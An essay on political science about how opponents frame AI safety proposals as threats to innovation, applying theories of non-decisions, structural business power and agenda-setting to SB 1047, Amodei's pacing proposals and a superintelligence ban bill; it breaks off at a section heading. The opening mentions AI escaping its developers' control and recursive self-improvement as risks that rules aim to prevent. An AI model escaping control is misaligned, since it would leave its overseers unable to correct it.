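# How framing AI safety proposals as threats to innovation affects their place on the policy agenda

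## The argument that AI safety rules threaten innovation

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have argued over whether companies that build advanced artificial intelligence should have to test their systems, report the results and withhold systems that fail. Supporters of such rules want to prevent severe harms, such as AI helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or escaping its developers' control. Opponents often reply that the rules would slow technical progress, drive companies elsewhere or let China take the lead. Whether they are right may depend on the rule, and economists have some evidence on this. A separate question is whether officials who hear this argument stop considering the proposals, weaken them or withdraw them.

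In political science, a *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others. A speaker can present a testing requirement as protection against catastrophe or as a delay to American industry. Speakers use the threat-to-innovation frame when they present a safety proposal mainly as harmful to technical progress, growth or national competitiveness. A counter-frame is a rival presentation of the same proposal, for example as a matter of national security.

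Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out this view in full in *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, published in The National Interest soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He argued that a small, well-funded lobby had persuaded the US and British governments to regulate AI because of fears supported by little evidence. He wrote that Americans would lose the technology's benefits and rivals would have a chance to match or overtake the United States, so the safety rules themselves endangered national security.

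McBride thought the safety side was winning and called its lobbying "remarkably successful". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that a "swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation" reversed the federal government's position in the following years. Each camp believes the other's rhetoric has prevailed, which is a good reason not to rely on either camp's account of its effects.

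### What safety proposals ask for

A safety proposal is a demand that AI developers or governments act to reduce serious harm from AI. The least restrictive kind is disclosure, where a developer publishes a report on how it tests its models and what risks it found, but nobody has to stop doing anything.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, climbed a good part of the range above that within six months. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By September he wanted developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, put it, "risk prevention has time to keep up". At the end of November Amodei (2026),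 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning independent inspectors who work inside a company with an employee's access
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- a pacing of frontier development in general

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it deemed unsafe, and that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

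In September 2026, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override the states' own AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could not train or modify such systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. The bill would also ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly breach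 certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The innovation objection works differently across this range of proposals. Opponents of a published report have to show that the paperwork is heavy enough to slow research. Opponents of a pause do not have to show that it would slow development, since its sponsors intend it to, so the dispute is over whether slowing down is justified. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore accepts, against a pause, a version of the argument that others use against him.

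### Four versions of the frame

Speakers tend to treat the versions of this argument as one, but each assumes a different chain of cause and effect, so an amendment that addresses one may not address another.

**Lost growth.** On 15 August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress wrote to California governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047, a state bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for their most advanced models. The letter, quoted by the AI Now Institute, expressed concern about "the innovation economy of California". The reasoning is that compliance takes money and staff time, so products arrive later or never, and the state loses the jobs and revenue they would have brought. By this reasoning, lighter requirements should lead to smaller losses.

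**Firms leaving.** Six days later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. This version of the argument depends on their having somewhere to go and a reason to think moving would help. A company can escape a rule that applies where it does its research by moving the research, but if the rule applies where it sells, moving doesn't help unless it also gives up its customers there.

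In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that its lobbying threatened American start-ups. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which openly sides with Sacks. Regulatory capture occurs when firms bend regulation to their own advantage. A large company may come to favor a rule that imposes a fixed cost, because a cost it barely notices can put a smaller company out of business.

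A related worry is about open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines and modify. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in November 2026 that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He added that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" against cheaper rivals, and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. Legislators usually respond to the objection about start-ups with a size threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders and Casar bill. This exempts small firms, but not a well-funded laboratory that gives its largest models away.

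**Defeat by China.** In June 2026 Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar, said that with "an FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines before they can be sold in America) "we could lose this AI race to China". He put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right about the lead, a delay of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly a fifth to a half of it. This is an upper bound, because it assumes the delay stops all progress in America and none in China. The remedy that fits this concern is an agreement with China rather than a lighter rule at home, and Amodei's September essay proposed international coordination alongside continued export controls.

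By August 2026 Sacks was combining several of these arguments in one speech. He called a plan for pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He said models would wait in line, the United States would slow down "horribly", China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture". The arguments about capture and China are in some tension, because the first assumes that the large laboratories would profit from the rule and the second that it would harm them. Both can hold if a rule slows every American developer and the small ones most. An exemption for small developers would then address the complaint about capture but not the one about China.

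People who don't want fewer rules also warn of regulatory capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, warned that Amodei's plan could produce "safety-washing or regulatory capture", with companies continuing to act dangerously under a stamp of approval. Common Dreams reports their objection alongside calls for an outright ban.

Not everyone who mentions innovation uses the threat frame. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that "you don't want to stifle innovation", but immediately added that Congress could put guardrails around the most consequential threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, *Deseret News*, 2026). He treated protecting innovation as a condition the rules should meet rather than a reason to drop them. Senator John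 Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, offers a fuller counter-frame. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that he would race China and also regulate the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

### Where a proposal can stop

The policy agenda is the set of issues and proposals that officials are seriously considering at a given time. A proposal's progress can be divided into seven steps: officials ignore it, discuss it, introduce it as a bill, hear it in committee, vote on it, enact it and carry it out. Someone can stop, weaken or undo it at any step.

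The first stage is the hardest to observe because a demand that no official takes up produces no bill or vote. Political scientists call the suppression of a demand at this stage a non-decision. Discussion is easier to observe. Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI in 2023 and called in technology leaders from across the country. Three years later, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Hickenlooper complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Republicans had led both chambers for the last two of those years, and had called AI a priority while focusing mostly on innovation.

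Introducing a bill is comparatively easy. Sanders introduced his on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. Each chamber sent its version to a committee, and The Standard reports no movement beyond that. A committee chair is a gatekeeper who can stop a proposal from going further, so senators care a lot about which committee gets the subject. When Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI for the Congress that meets in January 2027, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Sponsors can also give up at this stage, as the European Commission did in February 2025 when it withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability.

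A proposal can stay on the agenda under the same name while its sponsors or opponents weaken it, often through changes to the text that few people follow. In August 2024 a California Assembly committee removed several provisions from SB 1047 before sending it to the floor. In the U.S. Senate, the September draft contained a power to block unsafe models, and an industry draft followed in October. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the industry draft would have limited that power to models that pose an imminent catastrophic harm and would have overridden certain state laws. He also says it is the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted.

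The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Now Institute says he faced "immense pressure", which is surely true, but the sequence of events cannot show that the innovation argument influenced him more than other considerations. Biden issued his October 2023 executive order without a vote in Congress, and President Trump was able to rescind it the same way soon after he returned to office in January 2025. Trump's replacement order targeted policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation".

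According to the same institute, European officials face growing pressure to interpret existing rules flexibly enough to weaken their effect without changing their wording.

Delay can damage an AI safety proposal as much as defeat. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A bill that spends two years in committee may emerge with thresholds and tests designed for models that are no longer in use.

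### Changing the weights without changing the facts

How could a frame move a legislator at all, if it tells her nothing new? Psychologists who study framing often answer with an expectancy-value formula, which treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

Attitude = Σ (vᵢ × wᵢ)

Here *v* is how good or bad she thinks the proposal is on a given consideration, and *w* is how much that consideration counts in her judgement. The weights in the example below add up to one, so giving more weight to one consideration leaves less for the others.

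Suppose a person is judging a proposal for mandatory testing before release. She rates its effect on safety at +4 and its effect on innovation at −3. At first she gives safety a weight of 0.6 and innovation 0.4, so the total is 2.4 − 1.2 = +1.2, and she supports the proposal. After a week of hearing about China and lost start-ups, her weights shift to 0.3 and 0.7. The total is now 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9, and she opposes the proposal, even though her ratings of its effects haven't changed. She opposes it once the weight on safety drops below 3/7, or about 0.43.

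Persuasion by new information works on the other term. In September 2026 Sacks suggested that fears of harm from AI are overblown, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." That is a claim about the facts. If the legislator believes it, testing has less harm to prevent, and its value to her falls. Let it fall from +4 to +0.5 with the original weights in place, and she arrives at the same −0.9:

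| | Safety: value × weight | Innovation: value × weight | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | +4 × 0.6 | −3 × 0.4 | +1.2 |
| After the frame | +4 × 0.3 | −3 × 0.7 | −0.9 |
| After new information | +0.5 × 0.6 | −3 × 0.4 | −0.9 |

Her vote would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask what she believes about the risks and costs as well as whether she supports the bill.

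The formula also works for counter-frames. Hickenlooper's comparison with nuclear weapons might add a third consideration, national security, on which she values testing at +3. If the weights are 0.3 for safety, 0.3 for security and 0.4 for innovation, her attitude is 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.2 = +0.9, which makes her a supporter again.

Real arguments can target values and weights at once. McBride, for example, tells his readers that the dangers lack evidence and that American leadership is at stake. The same sentence can also affect listeners differently. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China" may be news to one senator and remind another of something she had stopped thinking about. Changing weights need not be a trick. If a senator had never considered what testing would cost, a speaker who made her think about it may have improved her judgement, even though he told her nothing she did not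 know.

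## How power can keep a proposal from being decided

The legislator in the example above can vote on mandatory testing, but most bills never come to a vote. Since the 1950s, political scientists have argued over whether anyone can show that power, rather than lack of interest or time, kept officials from deciding on a proposal. They argued mostly about American cities, but the claim that the innovation argument has kept AI safety off the agenda is of the same kind and faces the same difficulties.

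### Counting who wins

In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter claimed in books that small elites ran the United States and its cities. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, objected in 1958 that neither had examined a series of actual decisions. To show that an elite rules, he wrote, a researcher has to identify a well-defined group, take a fair sample of important decisions on which its preferences conflicted with those of other groups, and find that it regularly got its way.

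Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, *Who Governs?* (1961), covered urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he counted proposing the winning option or vetoing someone else's as a success, and proposing an option that lost as a defeat. He treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city. Steven Lukes, a political theorist and critic of Dahl, grants in *Power* (2005) that the method did not guarantee this conclusion. It would have found an elite in a town where one group made all the decisions.

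The method suits a case like California's SB 1047, where the sponsor, the legislature and the governor all left a record and the opponents won. But it can't count cases where a senator's staff decide not to draft a testing bill because they expect colleagues to call it anti-innovation. Dahl thought such gaps mattered little because American politics had so many independent points of entry that any dissatisfied group could find a politician to speak for it. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 supports his view, because few demands on AI developers go further, yet it had sponsors in both chambers.

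Lukes answers that Dahl studied groups that had gained access to the political system and never looked at attempts that failed. Dahl had also argued that voters influence politicians between elections, because politicians think ahead to the next one. Politicians can anticipate a company's reaction in the same way, and avoid a subject they expect the company to dislike.

### The mobilization of bias

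Dahl's critics took their central idea from another political scientist, E. E. Schattschneider. He argued in 1960 that every form of political organization encourages some conflicts and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He called this the mobilization of bias. It includes the values, beliefs, rules and routines that regularly benefit some people and disadvantage others, even if nobody designed them to. For example, a legislature with an old commerce committee and no committee on technological risk has an obvious place to send complaints about compliance costs, but has to improvise when someone warns of a catastrophe.

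In their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power," Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz of Bryn Mawr College agreed that power shows in who wins decisions, but argued that it has a second face, the power to stop a proposal from coming up at all. As Stone (2006) points out, they sided with neither Hunter's method nor Dahl's. According to David Baldwin in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the article became the most cited that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005.

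A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. Their example was Springdale, a small town studied by two sociologists, where school administrators had serious grievances. The administrators decided to keep quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled all its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. Refusing a request from them would have been a decision, but the town never received one, so a tally like Dahl's would have no entry for their grievances.

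Critics complained that nobody could study non-decisions, and the 1970 book *Power and Poverty* tightened the concept. It defined a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, even if the decision-maker did not consciously try to shut anyone out. The challenge might die before anyone voices it, stay hidden, or fail to reach the people able to decide. It might also be thwarted later, when officials carry out the policy. Including that last stage stretches the term too far. A legislature that has enacted a law has decided something, and if poor enforcement counts as a non-decision, so does almost any disappointing result. The term is more useful for what happens before a decision.

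### Why someone gives way

Bachrach and Baratz spent most of their 1963 article distinguishing power from related concepts such as authority and force. They imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he fears the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If he stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised authority. If another man rushes the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force, and his power has failed because the man did not obey.

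By their definition, power requires a conflict of values or aims, compliance, and a threat. A person complies because she fears losing something she values more than what she gives up by complying. The threat has to be credible, and she has to understand what the other party wants from her.

Now replace the sentry with a company's lobbyist, and the man in uniform with a senator who drops a testing bill after hearing that it would harm innovation. Her reasons could be any of these:

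| Why the senator drops the bill | Term |
|---|---|
| She fears that the company will close its offices in her state | Power |
| She finds the argument reasonable by her own standards | Authority |
| She finds it unconvincing but follows colleagues she respects | Influence |
| She goes along with the general mood, hardly noticing that there was a choice | Manipulation |

When a bill disappears after a lobbyist argues that it would harm innovation, an outside observer can't tell from those events why a senator dropped it. If she found the argument reasonable, she changed her mind, and it would be odd to say that anyone suppressed the proposal. There would be much better reason to say so if she feared losing the company's offices in her state.

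Bachrach and Baratz also describe "false" authority, in which the listener wrongly assumes that the speaker could support a demand with reasons. A senator who hears that start-ups will leave may assume that someone has studied the matter. If she asks for the study, learns there isn't one, and still drops the bill, authority doesn't explain her decision.

The paper acknowledges that people cannot always tell which of these moved them. A young man who obeys his rich uncle may not know whether he does so because he admires wealthy men or because he wants the inheritance. A senator who respects technology founders and also hopes they will invest in her state could be just as unsure why she dropped the bill, so her own account would not settle the question.

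### Forms of non-decision

*Power and Poverty* ranks the ways of suppressing a demand from most to least direct. Framing a proposal as a threat to innovation could count as only some of them.

- **Force.** The authors had in mind the violence that kept civil rights demands out of politics in the American South. An argument about innovation cannot be this.
- **Sanctions and co-optation.** Opponents threaten the people making the demand, or the officials who might take it up, with a loss, or they win challengers over by giving them a place in the system. The frame becomes a threat when the speaker controls the loss. OpenAI's warning that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California was a prediction about other people. A company that says it will move its own laboratory is making a threat. Co-optation takes more than an argument, for example a seat on an advisory board.
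- **Appeal to an accepted value or procedure.** Opponents call the demand unpatriotic or socialist, or say that it has not come through the proper channels, and officials then feel free to ignore its content. The innovation frame fits best here. Hardly any American politician is against innovation, so the label "anti-innovation" may be enough to end a discussion.
- **Changing the rules.** Opponents add a new procedure or principle that later demands will have to get past. Trump's 2025 order against policies that hinder American AI innovation comes close to this, because it turned the frame into an instruction that officials must apply to proposals nobody has made yet.

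The same speaker can move between these forms. A trade association might first call a bill anti-innovation, then mention that its members are looking at sites in Texas, and finally ask for a rule requiring every AI bill to include an estimate of its effect on competitiveness. Such a rule could be sensible, but it would make safety proposals harder to advance without hindering proposals to subsidize AI.

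### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz held that an investigator who finds no grievance, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are. Lukes rejected this in the first edition of his book, in 1974. He argued that the most effective use of power is to prevent grievances from arising, by shaping people's perceptions and preferences so that they accept their place, perhaps because "they can see or imagine no alternative to it". He called this the third dimension of power; the first two are winning decisions and controlling the agenda. The conflict is then a latent one between what the powerful want and what the others would want if they could choose freely.

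Someone who believes that nothing can slow AI down will not write to her senator asking for a pause, so no lobbyist will have to oppose her. Lukes might count this as power if years of company messages gave her that belief, but probably not if she reached it by reading both sides. Rational persuasion falls between these cases. The speaker causes the listener to think something she would not otherwise have thought, which resembles power, but the listener also accepts the reasons for herself. Lukes says he sees no way to resolve this, so even on the broadest of these theories, it is doubtful whether an innovation argument that persuades by its reasons counts as power.

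Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who sided with Dahl, complained that an analyst who can decide what people's real interests are can dismiss every disagreement as false consciousness. Lukes replies that people must identify their own interests, choosing with some independence from whoever holds power over them, for instance through democratic participation.

Lukes had defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests, but in 2005 he accepted that the powerful can also serve the interests of others. His examples, according to Baldwin, include seat belts, teaching and parenting. He had also written as if each person had a single set of interests, and he now said that people's interests are multiple and conflict. That makes his third dimension of power harder to apply to AI. A person may want both protection from a catastrophe and the medicines that faster progress might bring,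 and someone who reminds her of the medicines is not hiding her interests from her.

### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson made the best-known attempt to study a non-decision with evidence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He asked why some American cities made dirty air a political issue much earlier than others, and showed that differences in pollution and social make-up could not fully explain it. He compared East Chicago and Gary, neighboring steel cities in Indiana with equally dirty air and similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

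U.S. Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had several steel companies and weaker parties. In Crenson's account, U.S. Steel hardly had to do anything. Gary owed its existence and prosperity to the company, and for years people's expectation that it would dislike pollution controls was enough to keep the issue off the agenda. When campaigners did raise it, the company avoided taking a clear position, which left them with no opponent to argue against.

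Crenson also analyzed interviews with leaders in 51 cities and found that the issue tended to do badly where industry had a reputation for power. A polity that is "pluralistic in its decision-making", he wrote, "can be unified in its non-decision-making". Dahl could have been right about every decision he studied in New Haven and still have missed any power that kept issues from being decided.

The comparison between the two cities helps rule out the obvious explanations for the delay, since the air was equally bad in both. But the cities differed in their parties as well as their companies, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the delay. The larger survey helps, although it measures what leaders said about industry's power rather than the power itself.

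A newer comparison, *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* (Szymanski, 2025), asks why New Jersey built a stronger system of control after the Second World War while Ohio, a pioneer, fell behind. Both states were heavily industrialized and worried about keeping their economies competitive. Szymanski looks for another kind of cause in the legacies of earlier institutions and how they shaped bureaucratic politics. If two governments share the same economic worry but one regulates much more than the other, the worry cannot be the whole explanation.

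Baldwin raises a more basic objection to Lukes's view that the people of Gary had an interest in not breathing poison. Lukes repeatedly assumes, in parentheses, that cleaner air would not have put them out of work, and Baldwin says this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". If pollution controls would have forced furnaces to close, a steelworker who kept quiet may have made a reasonable choice.

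If an AI testing rule would cost a state a lot of investment, officials who don't take it up may just be weighing costs. If the cost would be trivial and they don't take it up because they fear a company's reaction, that looks more like Gary. So evidence about a rule's economic effects helps show both whether power kept it off the agenda and whether it was a good rule.

### The structural power of business

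Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the same part of Indiana, described a more explicit method in 1969. He said that sometimes a company only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation". The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018) reports that the pollution rules then went unenforced. Weigand was trying to enforce those rules, so he had reason to blame the companies for his difficulties, but he was also well placed to see what happened after such calls.

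A call like that is a threat, but the company may not have to make it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why in *Politics and Markets* (1977). A market economy lets business make many decisions that everyone depends on, such as what to produce, where to invest and how many people to employ. A government can forbid a company to do things, but it cannot easily order one to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials also know that voters punish them for unemployment, so they attend to what business needs before anyone asks. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

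Charles Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" describes how business decisions punish reform. When a legislature proposes a rule that owners expect to lower their profits, some of them postpone projects or locate them elsewhere. They do this for commercial reasons and need not intend to punish anyone. Jobs disappear, and voters blame the government. The next legislature, having seen this, does not propose the rule.

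Unlike structural power, lobbying requires companies to spend money and make a case, and it usually leaves a record of letters and meetings. If lobbying stops safety proposals, they should do worse where companies lobby harder. If structural power stops them, they should do worse where a government depends more on the industry's investment and the industry can relocate more easily, even if no company has lobbied.

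The two are hard to separate in practice, because officials act on what they believe investors will do, and lobbyists supply many of those beliefs. The innovation argument is often such a belief. In their letter about SB 1047, Representative Lofgren and her colleagues voiced the fear that Lindblom described. They may have formed it on their own, heard it from companies, or both, and we cannot determine which from the letter alone.

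Structural power also cannot explain why one government acts and another does not, because private owners control investment in every market economy. They controlled it in both East Chicago and Gary, yet East Chicago acted thirteen years earlier. Places differ in how much they depend on a few firms and in whether those firms could really leave. On both counts, a state that hosts most of an industry's laboratories may be more exposed than a state that only buys its products.

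### Tactics for denying a place on the agenda

Lindblom describes a pressure that works without anyone's effort. In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross examined the tactics opponents use against a proposal. They ranked these tactics by the effort and resources required, and expected opponents to start with the least demanding and move up if those fail.

The tactic that takes the fewest resources is to ignore the demand, either by denying that a problem exists or by refusing to recognize the people who raise it. If that fails, opponents can attack the demand by disputing the facts, or attack its sponsors by calling them dishonest, extreme or self-interested. They can also placate the sponsors, for example by setting up a committee, granting a small part of the demand, or promising to return to it later. Economic threats, legal harassment and violence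 take the most resources.

Several statements in the AI debate fit this scheme. David Sacks disputed the problem when he said that concern about AI was becoming a panic. He attacked a sponsor when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, as did Keegan McBride when he described a small and well-funded safety lobby. Placation is harder to identify. The working group on AI that senators from both parties formed in 2023 could have been a way to put the subject off or an honest attempt to learn about it, and the lack of legislation afterwards is consistent with either.

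Classifying a tactic under this scheme does not imply that it is unjustified. An attack on a sponsor may be accurate, and a company that asks for regulation may indeed expect to profit from it.

People rarely attack a proposal that they can safely ignore. So when officials and companies argue loudly that a safety rule would ruin innovation, the proposal has probably already gained some attention. Counting how often people make the innovation argument would therefore be a poor way to measure its power to keep proposals off the agenda, because people would make it least often where it, or simple neglect, had worked best.

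### Can anyone observe a non-event?

Polsby stated the main objection to all this in 1963. For every event there are infinitely many things that did not happen, and a researcher has to choose which of them to study. If she chooses ones that she thinks are important but the people who live there do not, she has prejudged the result. The one satisfactory way to choose that Polsby allowed was to study outcomes that a significant number of people wanted and did not get. But he added that if those people pursued their goal openly, a method like Dahl's had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

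Raymond Wolfinger, another of Dahl's defenders, added that inaction can't reliably be attributed to power. If a theory of rational behavior predicts that people in a smoky town will protest and they do not, power may have silenced them or the theory may be wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

Bachrach and Baratz replied that although a non-decision is invisible, a researcher can identify the grievance and the rules and values standing in its way, and study how one affects the other. Debnam (1975) was not persuaded, and wrote in *Nondecisions and Power* that their approach just "encourages concern for the minutiae of political action".

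In a 1971 comment on the debate, Frederick Frey suggested looking for a missing issue where there are glaring inequalities in things that people themselves say they value, and those who get less do not try to change this. This partly answers Polsby's complaint, because the values are the people's own rather than the researcher's. It does less to answer Wolfinger's, since people may put up with an inequality for reasons that have nothing to do with power.

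Frey sided only partly with the critics. Baldwin quotes him praising *Who Governs?* for its insights into non-issues, dominant values and biased rules of the game. Baldwin thinks the whole debate was about methods and measurement, and that Dahl's general concept of power could accommodate all of it.

Lukes first replies that something may have happened even if it is hard to prove. His second, more useful reply is that every claim that A exercised power over B, including all of Dahl's, implies that B would otherwise have acted differently. In an open conflict, it is clear what B would have done because everyone knows what the losing side wanted. Without open conflict, the researcher has to give other grounds for thinking B would have acted differently, and explain how A prevented B from doing so. Crenson used East Chicago to estimate what Gary would have done without a single dominant company.

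### A test for non-decisions

Put together, the objections and replies suggest four conditions that a claim of non-decision should meet.

1. A demand existed. Somebody asked for the measure, or left evidence of wanting it, such as a draft, a memo or a complaint to colleagues. This respects Polsby's rule that outsiders should not invent the issue.
2. The researcher can name a barrier that stood between the demand and a decision, such as a rule, a threat, a gatekeeper or a widespread expectation about how a company would react. This is the mechanism that Lukes asks for.
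3. Someone gained from the barrier, whether or not they built it. This comes from the idea of the mobilization of bias. It is the easiest condition to satisfy, since somebody gains from almost any outcome, so it proves little without the others.
4. The proposal would probably have advanced without the barrier. This is Lukes's counterfactual, and similar places or similar bills are the best evidence for it.

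Applied to the cases above and to an imaginary testing bill, the conditions give these results:

| | Springdale's schools | Gary before 1962 | A testing bill that a committee hears and votes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Yes | Doubtful in the early years | Yes |
| Barrier | Unanimous voting and rural values | Fear of U.S. Steel's reaction | None before the decision |
| Gain | Town leaders avoided a dispute | U.S. Steel postponed the cost of controls | Opponents of the bill |
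| Would have advanced | Unknown | Probably, judging by East Chicago | Does not arise |

Gary, Indiana, the standard example in this literature, does not clearly pass this test. If nobody there wanted pollution controls enough to leave a trace, the early silence is not a non-decision, although Lukes might still count it as his third dimension of power. The test is deliberately stricter than his theory. It will miss cases where power prevented any demand from arising, but it avoids treating every silence as evidence of power.

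The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because most bills fail anyway. Suppose that six in ten bills of a certain kind get a hearing when nobody calls them a threat to innovation, and only two in ten when somebody does. Of ten bills that face the charge, eight get no hearing, and four of those eight would have had one otherwise. The chance that the charge stopped any particular bill among the eight is therefore 50%. In general, if p₀ is the chance of a hearing without the charge and p₁ the chance with it,

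Share of failures due to the charge = (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

Now suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing without the charge and a 2% chance with it, which is closer to the usual fate of bills in Congress. The charge removes four-fifths of the bill's chances, but by the formula it accounts for only 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, of the failures among bills that face it. Both calculations assume that the bills are otherwise alike and that the charge never helps one. A researcher could therefore have good evidence that the innovation argument suppresses safety bills in general and still be unable to say that it stopped any particular one.

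A bill can also face two obstacles that would each have stopped it alone, such as a committee chair who thinks it is anti-innovation and a full calendar. Lukes would count both as exercises of power in one sense, though neither changed the result. Such a bill fails the fourth condition, because it would not have advanced even if the chair had changed his mind.

Open rejection on the merits fails the test because the proposal does get decided. A committee might hold a hearing on a testing bill, listen to engineers describe the risks and start-ups describe the costs, and vote the bill down because most members think the costs are greater. There was a demand, and the bill's opponents gained, but nothing kept the demand from a decision. The innovation argument was one of the reasons for that decision. If the argument was false, the committee decided badly, but it still decided. If such a rejection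 counted as keeping a proposal from being decided, supporters of safety rules could never lose an argument fairly. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was also a decision, however much pressure he was under.

The innovation argument becomes a barrier when it stops people from considering a proposal before anyone has examined whether the argument is true. A chair may refuse a hearing because a bill "sounds anti-innovation", or an aide may drop a draft because someone will call it that. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask how officials would have responded to a good answer from supporters, such as evidence that the rule would cost very little. If officials would have heard and considered the answer, and might have changed course, they were deciding on the merits; otherwise, the argument was a barrier.

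## How issues gain and lose official attention

Officials can judge an AI testing bill fairly only if they consider it, and most of the time they are busy with something else. Theorists of non-decisions ask who gains from this neglect. Other political scientists start from the shortage of attention and ask why officials ignore an issue for years and then pass a law within months, or lose interest in a bill that seemed certain to pass.

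### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, gives the best-known explanation of how issues gain and lose official attention. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon divided policymaking into three largely independent streams of activity.

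In the problem stream, people define a condition as a problem the government should fix. They point to statistics, complaints about existing programs, and focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw official attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, often before anyone has asked for them. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup". He called the work of getting others used to an idea "softening up". In a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Garbage Can*, he described specialists going to lunch, circulating papers and drafting bills, sometimes for years. An idea tends to survive if it looks workable and affordable and fits officials' values. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

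A policy window is a short period when someone can join the streams by connecting a recognized problem to a finished proposal and a government willing to act. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They need a solution ready because attention in Washington moves quickly and drafting is slow. Most windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016).

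Opponents of mandatory testing could use the innovation argument in any of the three streams. In the problem stream, they could say that the real problem is how slowly America is adopting AI. In the policy stream, they could press the argument on specialists during the softening up, to keep licensing off the list of serious options. In the politics stream, they could remind a new administration that it campaigned on growth. They could also ask for another study, which might delay the bill until the policy window closes, without their having to persuade anyone that the bill is bad.

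Kingdon's theory is much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. When a law passes, a historian can usually find a policy window for it, but a window that nobody used leaves little evidence.

### The streams in early American AI policy

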